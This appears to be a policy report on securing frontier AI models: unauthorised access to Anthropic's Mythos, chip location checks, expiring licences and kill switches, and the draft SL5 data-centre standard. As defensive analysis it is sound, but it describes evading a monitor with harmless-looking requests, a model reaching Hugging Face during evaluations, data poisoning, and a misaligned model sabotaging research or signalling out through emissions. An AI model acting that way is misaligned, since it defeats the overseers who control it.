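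The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Its members were more interested in playing with the technology than in causing trouble, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Anthropic priznao*. These claims seem to come from the group itself, which had good reason to play down what it had done. If they are true, they show that a monitoring system that looks for dangerous requests can miss an unauthorised user who asks for harmless things.

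Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the model's weights. The group's members sent requests and received answers, as a customer would. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen a copy. Fortune reported that they still had access when the story broke.

The group could still have done harm in those two weeks, given how Mythos Preview performed on AISI's simulated corporate network. But it isn't clear which safeguards applied to the vendor's access, so they may not have been able to use all of the model's hacking ability.

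A hard-to-guess address was poor protection, since anyone who knew Anthropic's naming habits could work it out. The server should have checked whether each user had permission to use that model. Anthropic could also have given its contractors access only to the models they needed.

### Why spies would leave a different record

The Ray gangs and the LLMjackers were motivated mainly by money, and the Mythos group mainly by curiosity. The Ray gangs could reach companies' private models but are known mainly for using the processors. That makes sense for a criminal, because mining cryptocurrency makes money immediately, while a model that one company has adapted for its own products may have no obvious buyer. The leaked weights of LLaMA and Mistral's model aren't evidence that stolen models sell, since the people who released them aren't known to have been paid.

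These cases don't show that states have the same motives as criminals, or that states aren't interested in AI servers. Mining is easy to notice because it keeps processors busy, raises the owner's bill and requires a connection to a mining pool. An intruder who spent half an hour copying the 240 gigabytes and then left would have been much harder to find. The Mythos group was caught because somebody told a journalist, which a spy wouldn't do. RAND's experts pointed out that the most ambitious state operations usually stay secret.

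The same cases don't show that states have succeeded, either. An exposed Ray cluster at a start-up is a much easier target than the servers where a leading developer keeps its weights, and the Mythos group didn't need to reach those servers.

An intelligence service could also have used these simple routes. It could have found the exposed clusters with an ordinary search engine for internet-connected devices and bribed a contractor for access to Mythos. A company worried about spies should therefore start by closing the routes that hobbyists and cryptocurrency gangs have already used.

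## Remote controls built into AI chips

The attackers in the earlier sections had to find or steal low-level access. Some researchers and politicians want chipmakers to build it into AI chips, so that a government could locate a chip or stop it from working.

The main reason for building remote controls into AI chips is smuggling. The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators detect. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these sales.

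Remote controls might also stop someone from running a stolen model on smuggled chips, but they would do little to stop a thief who rents chips from a legitimate cloud company.

### Checking where a chip is

The leading method for checking a chip's location uses "pings". A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for every millisecond of the round trip.

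If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. A reply from the Chinese mainland, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so he can't make a distant chip look close. For this reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers the method harder to fool than GPS in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. To fool the method, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a computer near the server.

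Each chip has its own key, so no one needs a master key. If a chip is in the wrong place, it keeps working and the server's operator alerts investigators. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

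CSET's researchers compared pings with inspections, video checks, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections met their standards. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that they replaced smuggled servers with dummies carrying copied serial numbers, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

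Pings work only once a chip is connected, so they reveal little while it is in a warehouse or on a ship. They also don't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### Licences that expire

A stricter design makes a chip stop unless its owner keeps getting permission to use it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a chipmaker could add this through a firmware update. A regulator signs a small licence file that allows one particular chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the steps in which a processor works. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence matches its identity number and that it hasn't used the licence before. It then counts down the cycles as it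 runs, and stops at zero until it gets another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a modern GPU, the licence would last about 588,000 seconds, or just under a week.

The chipmaker's key is more powerful than the regulator's. The regulator's key signs the licences, but the firmware that checks them is signed with the chipmaker's key, so anyone who controlled that key could release firmware with the check removed.

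A firmware check can also fail if somebody tampers with the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each checking licences independently. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

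In this design, the remaining allowance disappears whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, a hospital couldn't restart its AI system until it obtained new licences. The firmware version lets owners keep spare licences on the chip, which avoids this problem but also lets them stockpile enough to outlast a ban.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using expiring licences to pause large AI projects around the world, as well as to enforce export controls. A central authority could impose a pause by refusing to renew the licences.

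### Shutdown commands and limits on links

The simplest kill switch is a signed command that makes a chip stop working. The chipmaker or a government would hold the signing key, and the chip would ignore any command without a valid signature. Petrie rejects this approach because a command can't reliably reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown location. Smugglers could disconnect their chips to avoid the command, while hospitals and other ordinary customers would mostly stay connected and remain exposed to it.

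Chipmakers could also limit how many chips can work together. The 1.05-terabyte model discussed earlier needs at least 14 GPUs, so GPUs that could each form fast links with only seven others couldn't run it at full speed. The chipmaker would sign a list of permitted neighbours, and each chip would check a neighbour's identity before connecting. If the check failed, the chip would still work alone. RAND researchers have called a group of chips limited in this way a "fixed set".

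Nvidia has already sold chips with a simpler limit that involves no key. Its A800, made for the Chinese market, could exchange data with other GPUs at up to 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100.

| Design | Who holds the key | What the chip does | If the check fails | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Each chip has its own | Signs a reply that a server times | Chip keeps working and investigators follow up | Prototype, and related Nvidia software in use |
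| Expiring licence | Regulator for licences, chipmaker for firmware | Checks that the licence is genuine, unused and meant for it | Chip stops | Published designs |
| Shutdown command | Chipmaker or government | Checks the command's signature | Chip ignores the command | Proposal |
| Limit on links | Chipmaker | Checks its neighbours' identities | Chip works without the fast link | Fixed speed limits sold, keyed version proposed |

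The prototype for location checks runs on an H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The other designs are further from use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) says the on-chip meters that could enforce a computing limit still need research. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

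A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes checking the model instead of the GPU's owner. The GPU would not load a powerful model without a safety certificate, which could stop people from running versions with the refusals removed. The post acknowledges that nobody knows who should issue the certificates or how to establish that a model is safe. Its proof of concept runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the systems that TEE.fail broke.

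### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to track chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied the allegation, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that a secret backdoor could never be good because it would give hackers a way into the chip.

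Outsiders can't fully check this denial because much of Nvidia's firmware is closed. China had some reason to suspect American intentions. Two weeks later, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, though such trackers don't give anyone control of the chips. China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips, which gave it a commercial reason to make buyers distrust Nvidia.

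### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal that worried China was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) would accept inspections, company statements or pings, none of which requires a kill switch.

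Supporters argue that tracking could help American chipmakers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the government could approve more exports if it had a better way to catch smugglers. The group also says that pings don't enable surveillance. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

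Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He recalls its representatives saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

By November 2026 the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the sponsors won the consent of the last lawmaker they needed to put it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

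Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. The system for finding chips could then also be used to stop them.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that shows customers where their GPUs are. The software was optional (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*), and Nvidia said it contained no kill switch (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025).

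The customer installs an open-source program that collects data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. The program can't change how the GPUs run. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It said it wanted "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia gave no start date for the rule and no penalties for breaking it, according to Voltgrid News and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas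 now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Smugglers are unlikely to install a program that reports them. The rule could still help if Nvidia keeps a list of the GPUs each customer bought and investigates any that stop reporting.

Monitoring software can be a security risk. In October 2026 the security company Lava disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter, a different Nvidia tool, that let outsiders crash a data centre's monitoring. Lava also found copies of the tool exposed to the internet, where anyone could see which GPUs their owners had. These GPUs included 32 advanced B300s at Chinese internet addresses, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). An internet address can be misleading about location, and Lava said its finding didn't prove that anyone had broken export rules.

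### What a stolen key could do

Nvidia's warning applies most clearly to shutdown commands. If one key worked for a whole generation of chips, someone who stole it could stop every connected one of them, whether it belonged to a hospital, an army or a rival's laboratory. If the chips accepted commands over the internet, the thief wouldn't have to break into each owner's network.

A thief who steals the key that signs expiring licences can keep his own chips running. To shut down other people's chips, he would have to stop the regulator from issuing licences. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping backups in several places.

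Attackers could stop AI chips just by taking down the service that renews their licences. Suppose all chips run continuously on seven-day licences, their renewal dates are spread evenly over the week, and their owners keep no spare licences. A two-day outage would then stop about 29% of the chips (two sevenths), and a week-long outage would stop all of them.

A stolen key would also be hard to replace in Petrie's hardware design, which fixes the matching public key in the chip's circuits. He suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft affects fewer chips.

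The best argument for location checks is that they avoid most of this danger. Someone who steals one chip's key can impersonate that chip but can't switch off any others. An attacker who took over the servers that send the pings could learn where chips are or raise false alarms. That could be serious for a secret military site, but the chips would keep working.

Many foreign customers have a bigger worry than theft. An army that buys American chips may be more afraid that the US government will use its own key during a dispute, and better protection against thieves would not prevent that.

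### Lessons from the Clipper chip

In 1993, the US government tried to build a different type of access into hardware. Its Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency, would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the system without either half of the key. Clipper sent a block of data with each call so that investigators could identify the chip and decrypt the call. A 16-bit checksum was meant to prevent users from replacing this block with a fake. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random fakes until one passed. The call remained encrypted, but investigators could no longer listen to it.

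Blaze's attack shows that splitting a key doesn't protect the rest of a system, and that the people a control is aimed at may find a way around it before thieves get hold of it. The attack isn't evidence that thieves will get hold of a chip's remote control, because it didn't let criminals hear other people's calls. Few customers outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. An AI chip that depends on American permission could be similarly hard to sell abroad.

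### Splitting keys and opening designs

Supporters of expiring licences can reply that they have better tools than Clipper's designers had. Petrie suggests requiring each licence to have signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds. A thief would then have to steal several keys.

The number of signatures required also determines how easily somebody can stop the chips. If a licence needs *t* signatures from *n* regulators, a thief needs *t* keys, but a saboteur has to block only *n* − *t* + 1 regulators. If two of three regulators must sign, a thief needs two keys and a saboteur has to block two regulators. If all three must sign, a thief needs three keys, but a single regulator can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

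An international version could give one key each to China and the US, and others to neutral countries. That would be better than a switch that one government controls, provided neither China nor the US could block licences by itself. It would also require more agreement between the two than exists today.

Another of Clipper's weaknesses was that its encryption method was classified. The chip in Petrie's main design contains only public keys, so the manufacturer could publish the chip's design without giving away a secret. Independent auditors could then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the published design. If 1% of the chips had a hidden change, auditors who examined 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). They would probably miss a change made only to a few chips meant for one customer.

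### The keys that chipmakers already hold

The strongest reply to Nvidia is that it already has a comparable power. According to Nvidia documentation quoted by Petrie, the H100 authenticates its firmware before it starts. Nvidia could therefore sign an update that stopped the chip from working, and so could anyone who stole the signing key or persuaded an employee to misuse it. Such an update could act as a kill switch, even though Nvidia can truthfully say it hasn't built one.

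In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole and leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. The certificates were for Windows software, so the theft isn't evidence that anyone has obtained the keys for GPU firmware.

An update can cause damage even when nobody steals anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing some hospitals to cancel surgeries.

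Even so, someone who holds a firmware key has less power than someone who issues expiring licences, because the update still has to be installed. A careful data centre can try it on a single server first, and an offline machine keeps working with its old firmware. A chip that needs a weekly licence stops working unless the licence is renewed. Regulators could give hospitals and armed forces licences that last for years, but anyone who stole one of those chips could use it until the licence expired.

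## The Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres

A developer that wants to keep a capable state away from its models has to block every route of attack. Guards can't stop someone from remotely exploiting a flaw in a server's management controller, and a bribed technician can get in even if all the software is up to date. RAND's 2024 study of model weights made this point and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number.

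| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary security products, a reputable cloud provider, multifactor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, hardware security keys for staff, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them hard, searches for hidden devices, two independent layers of defence |
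| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, no personal devices near the machines, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights cut off from all outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, defences against side channels, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

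The number of layers rises because a stronger attacker is more likely to know a method that nobody has planned for. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, he would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, but one employee with the right keys can often open several of them.

RAND defined systems at the four lower levels as "likely" able to stop their attackers, but for SL5 it more cautiously required only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it thought that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most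 capable states.

### A first draft for the top level

RAND offered its lists as guidance, not as a standard that an auditor could apply. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to write an auditable standard for the top level. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out the group's first draft, version 0.1.

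The draft Security Level 5 standard assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state behind them. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. The draft argues that such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and that rival states would badly want to steal the model or sabotage the work. It therefore covers research and software as well as the model's weights, along with incoming data that an attacker could poison and outputs that an attacker could use to copy the model. The company decides which models need this protection.

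The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. NIST leaves blanks in its controls, and an overlay fills them in. One control requires an organisation to use a variety of technologies for components of its choice. Thiergart and colleagues filled in that blank with the encryption devices on links between sites. Each link must have at least two of these devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

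The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants companies to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The 43 controls in the first version therefore cover the measures that need years of planning. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't easily shield a finished building or add a security feature to a finished chip. To reach SL5, a company that met all 43 would also need most of the usual controls for a high-security network, which later versions are meant to map.

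The draft is uneven, too. Of its 14 controls on procurement and supply chains, ten mostly refer the reader to another NIST document.

### A network with no way out

The buildings contain Red Zones, hardened areas modelled on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. The SL5 Network runs inside these zones and has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the machines that hold or use the weights.

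This separation would have prevented several of the incidents described earlier. Criminals couldn't have used a search engine to find a Ray cluster on such a network, and nobody could have reached Claude Mythos Preview by guessing its address. If OpenAI had run its cyber evaluations on such a network, its model would have had no route to Hugging Face.

The drawback is that customers cannot connect to the data centre. SL5 in this form therefore suits a model that a company keeps for its own research. The company would have to run its public chatbot elsewhere, with weaker protection.

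Each enclave also has a hardware limit on outgoing data, in case an intruder gets past every other defence. The standard doesn't set a figure for the limit because it depends on the size of the model. It suggests ways for a company to stay under the limit, such as removing a model's long intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

Machines in an enclave may run only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Every Rowhammer attack on a GPU so far has required the attacker to run their own program, which these rules would prevent. Researchers can work faster in the rest of the SL5 Network, where experiments written by AI models run on confined machines with few permissions.

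Incoming data goes first to a separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned training data, jailbreaks and similar attacks, and people review what the software flags. This screening is the weakest part of the design. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. In the largest published test of data poisoning, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

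### Shielding

Cutting a computer off from outside networks doesn't stop leaks through side channels. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding, soundproof walls and filtered power, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Machines that process protected models also go into shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) over a wide range of frequencies.

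Published side-channel experiments have recovered weights only from small devices, but this may be partly because little research has been done. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that AI chips are probably poorly defended against such attacks, and that independent researchers struggle to study the chips because their designs are secret. More speculatively, Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out.

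The Security Level 5 standard leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. Someone should measure what a large cluster emits before a company pays to shield thousands of racks.

### Vetting staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees (SenL-1) to the custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From SenL-3 upwards, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the top two levels, the company also interviews staff and their referees. Custodians accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. Any operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of them a custodian.

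These rules would make it harder to bribe one technician or plant one spy. But a private company can't lawfully consult intelligence files, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor people. The authors doubt that private vetting is enough for the attacker they have in mind, and suggest companies may need the government's help.

The rule on entering a Red Zone looks hard to apply. Only people at SenL-5 may go in without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Every computer on the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, including those in an office in San Francisco. Read literally, these rules require every researcher who uses the network to be at SenL-5 or to be escorted all day by someone who is. If a company had 200 such researchers and one escort could watch five of them, it would need 40 escorts on every shift. If it moved the researchers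 up to SenL-5 instead, the most trusted group would no longer be small. A later version of the standard will probably need a lighter rule for offices, where people use the network but can't touch the machines that hold the weights.

### One accelerator, from factory to operation

The hardware rules are easiest to follow through the life of one accelerator, a GPU or similar chip.

**Design.** In its contract with the chipmaker, the AI company specifies the security features it wants. It has to do this before the chipmaker sends the finished design to the factory, because nobody can add these features to the silicon afterwards.

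**Manufacture.** The factory gives the chip a secret identity key, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. The chipmaker has to guard against tampering, since a backdoor in the silicon could bypass every later check. It also has to vet its key staff and require its subcontractors to accept the same security terms.

**Delivery.** The company tests a sample of the chips. It tries to read each chip's protected memory from the server, checks that the chip can produce a valid attestation, and tries to load unsigned firmware, which the chip should reject. Inspectors can also X-ray chips to look for physical changes. But if ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 had a hidden change and the company examined 300, it would have only about a 26% chance of examining any of the ten (1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>).

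**Installation.** Two custodians bring the chip in through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that never open together, and fit it in a shielded rack. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and records what it loaded. It signs this record so that other accelerators can check the record before they exchange data with the chip.

The model's weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the server's access to the chip's memory, then decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the results before restoring the server's access, and encrypts everything it sends to other chips. An intruder with root control of the server, which GPUBreach can provide, would see only encrypted data. Because the chip proves its own identity, an attacker could no longer obtain the weights just by forging an attestation from the server's main processor, as in TEE.fail.

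Chips on the market don't yet do all this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only signed code, someone who controls the server might arrange permitted operations in an order that leaks data. To prevent this, the chip could refuse any sequence that the company hasn't approved, as in the research design Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could merge small operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole.

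Even if a chip had every feature on the list, a thief with the chipmaker's signing key could turn the other protections off. The company might notice the change in the chip's startup record. It would be safer if the chip also required the company's own signature on firmware, since the thief would then need two keys.

### What the authors don't know

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any encryption device can protect a long-distance link between sites from a state attacker. Their draft therefore keeps each enclave in one building and allows no direct network link between enclaves. Data that exceeds the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

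This would make it difficult to train one model at several sites. For the model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each round of training produces a correction for every parameter, or about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each. A courier who carried one set of corrections a day would move as much data as a steady 194-megabit-per-second connection. But ordinary training combines the corrections after every round, many times a day, and the sites would have to work separately for a whole day between deliveries. The authors suggest that this might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but they call the idea speculative.

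They also don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Chips take years to develop, so chipmakers would already have to be planning features for 2028. With few suppliers to choose from, even a large AI company has limited power to demand changes.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. The draft leaves open whether this gives any meaningful assurance. Self-certification gives outsiders very little, because they would have only the company's word. Hiring an outside inspector would cost far less than the building.

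The draft also describes a misaligned AI model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre. Many of the measures against spies would also help against this threat, but this version has none designed specifically for it.

### Where developers stand

AI companies say little in public about which level they have reached. The bandwidth limits Anthropic announced in 2025 are one measure that RAND places at SL4, but adopting a single measure from a level isn't enough to reach it. The standard thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI by name, which is evidence of interest, though it warns that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse it.

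The overall estimates come from outsiders. In *Security*, a conference talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that no company had said so publicly. Her guess is informed by her work, which brings her into contact with these companies, but it is well over a year old, and her organisation exists to close the security gap.

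In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's study of weights, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no commitment to concrete security measures for a similar danger. These were the policies of 2025, and a company may protect its models better than it promises to. Still, the policies show how little governments could hold the companies to at that time.

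IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the present course AI companies will probably automate AI research before any of them reaches SL5.

### What law and policy ask for

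No law requires SL5. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models and the infrastructure they run on. The accompanying code of practice from July 2025 asks signatories to plan for at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3.

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for standards for high-security AI data centres, and officials have begun work on them. For an online workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026, NIST (2026) listed talks on the SL5 overlay, an SL3 standard from RAND, and AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres. If Thiergart's estimate was roughly right, the SL3 standard could be more immediately useful to most developers.

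A few days later, NIST and CAISI published a joint draft for comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It starts from NIST's existing guidance for scientific supercomputers and examines how AI data centres differ. It covers computing, data storage, access and management, but leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. Those areas include much of what companies must plan years ahead, according to the SL5 standard. The guidance is voluntary, so private companies can ignore it.

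In the meantime, developers can use general security standards. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends protecting unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the strictest baseline in NIST's SP 800-53 or an equivalent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds such standards sound for their original purposes, which don't include AI training. For example, ordinary security equipment inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most data in a training cluster moves between accelerators, too fast to inspect. Existing standards also don't adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of the unfinished model that are saved regularly during training and that a thief could steal. The foundation recommends overlays on existing standards, the approach the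 Task Force took.

### Cost against haste

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a government programme, but IAPS reports that American data-centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions a year. Nevo wants the government to own the facilities and run them with private partners. He argues that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that it puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't.

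Lost productivity could cost more than the buildings. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that companies couldn't replace their many technical staff who aren't US citizens. She thought that the extreme secrecy between teams in government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. RAND's experts disagreed most about such measures. If strict rules slow a company's research by several months, the company may lose as much of its lead as it would through theft.

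She argues for haste largely because of the risk of sabotage. Once AI systems do most AI research, she says, progress could be so fast that a company that lost days or weeks to an attack might never catch up. States would then have a reason to attack even if they had equally good models of their own. This is speculative, and she admits that nobody knows how long a delay would matter. The practical argument for starting early is stronger, because security features cost less in a new building than in an old one, according to IAPS, and companies are building at a record pace.

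A company can act on the practical argument without accepting the argument about sabotage. It could order chips with the right features and put shielded rooms in its next data centre, while its researchers kept working much as they do now. It would impose the escorts, the isolated network and the ban on interactive code only if it developed a model that needed them. This is what the Task Force means by keeping the option open, and it postpones most of the lost productivity.

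The main weakness of this plan is that a company would need six months to make the switch. A thief copying the 1.05-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second would finish in 97 days, a little over halfway through the switch. The company would therefore have to decide to switch before it had trained the model, or at least before it knew what the model could do. It would also be under commercial pressure to delay, and nobody outside the company could force it to act.

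A smaller facility could fill part of that gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says that companies or governments could build them now with proven technology. This is consistent with its more pessimistic view in 2024 because these facilities would do much less, with fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Nevo suggests that small pilots could also house a model found after training to be dangerous.

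A pilot would also provide evidence about whether the SL5 standard works. Its rules are based heavily on those for government facilities, and IAPS notes that foreign attackers often breach even high-security government systems. The claim that the standard could stop a state will rest on expert opinion until someone builds an SL5 facility and lets a skilled team attack it.
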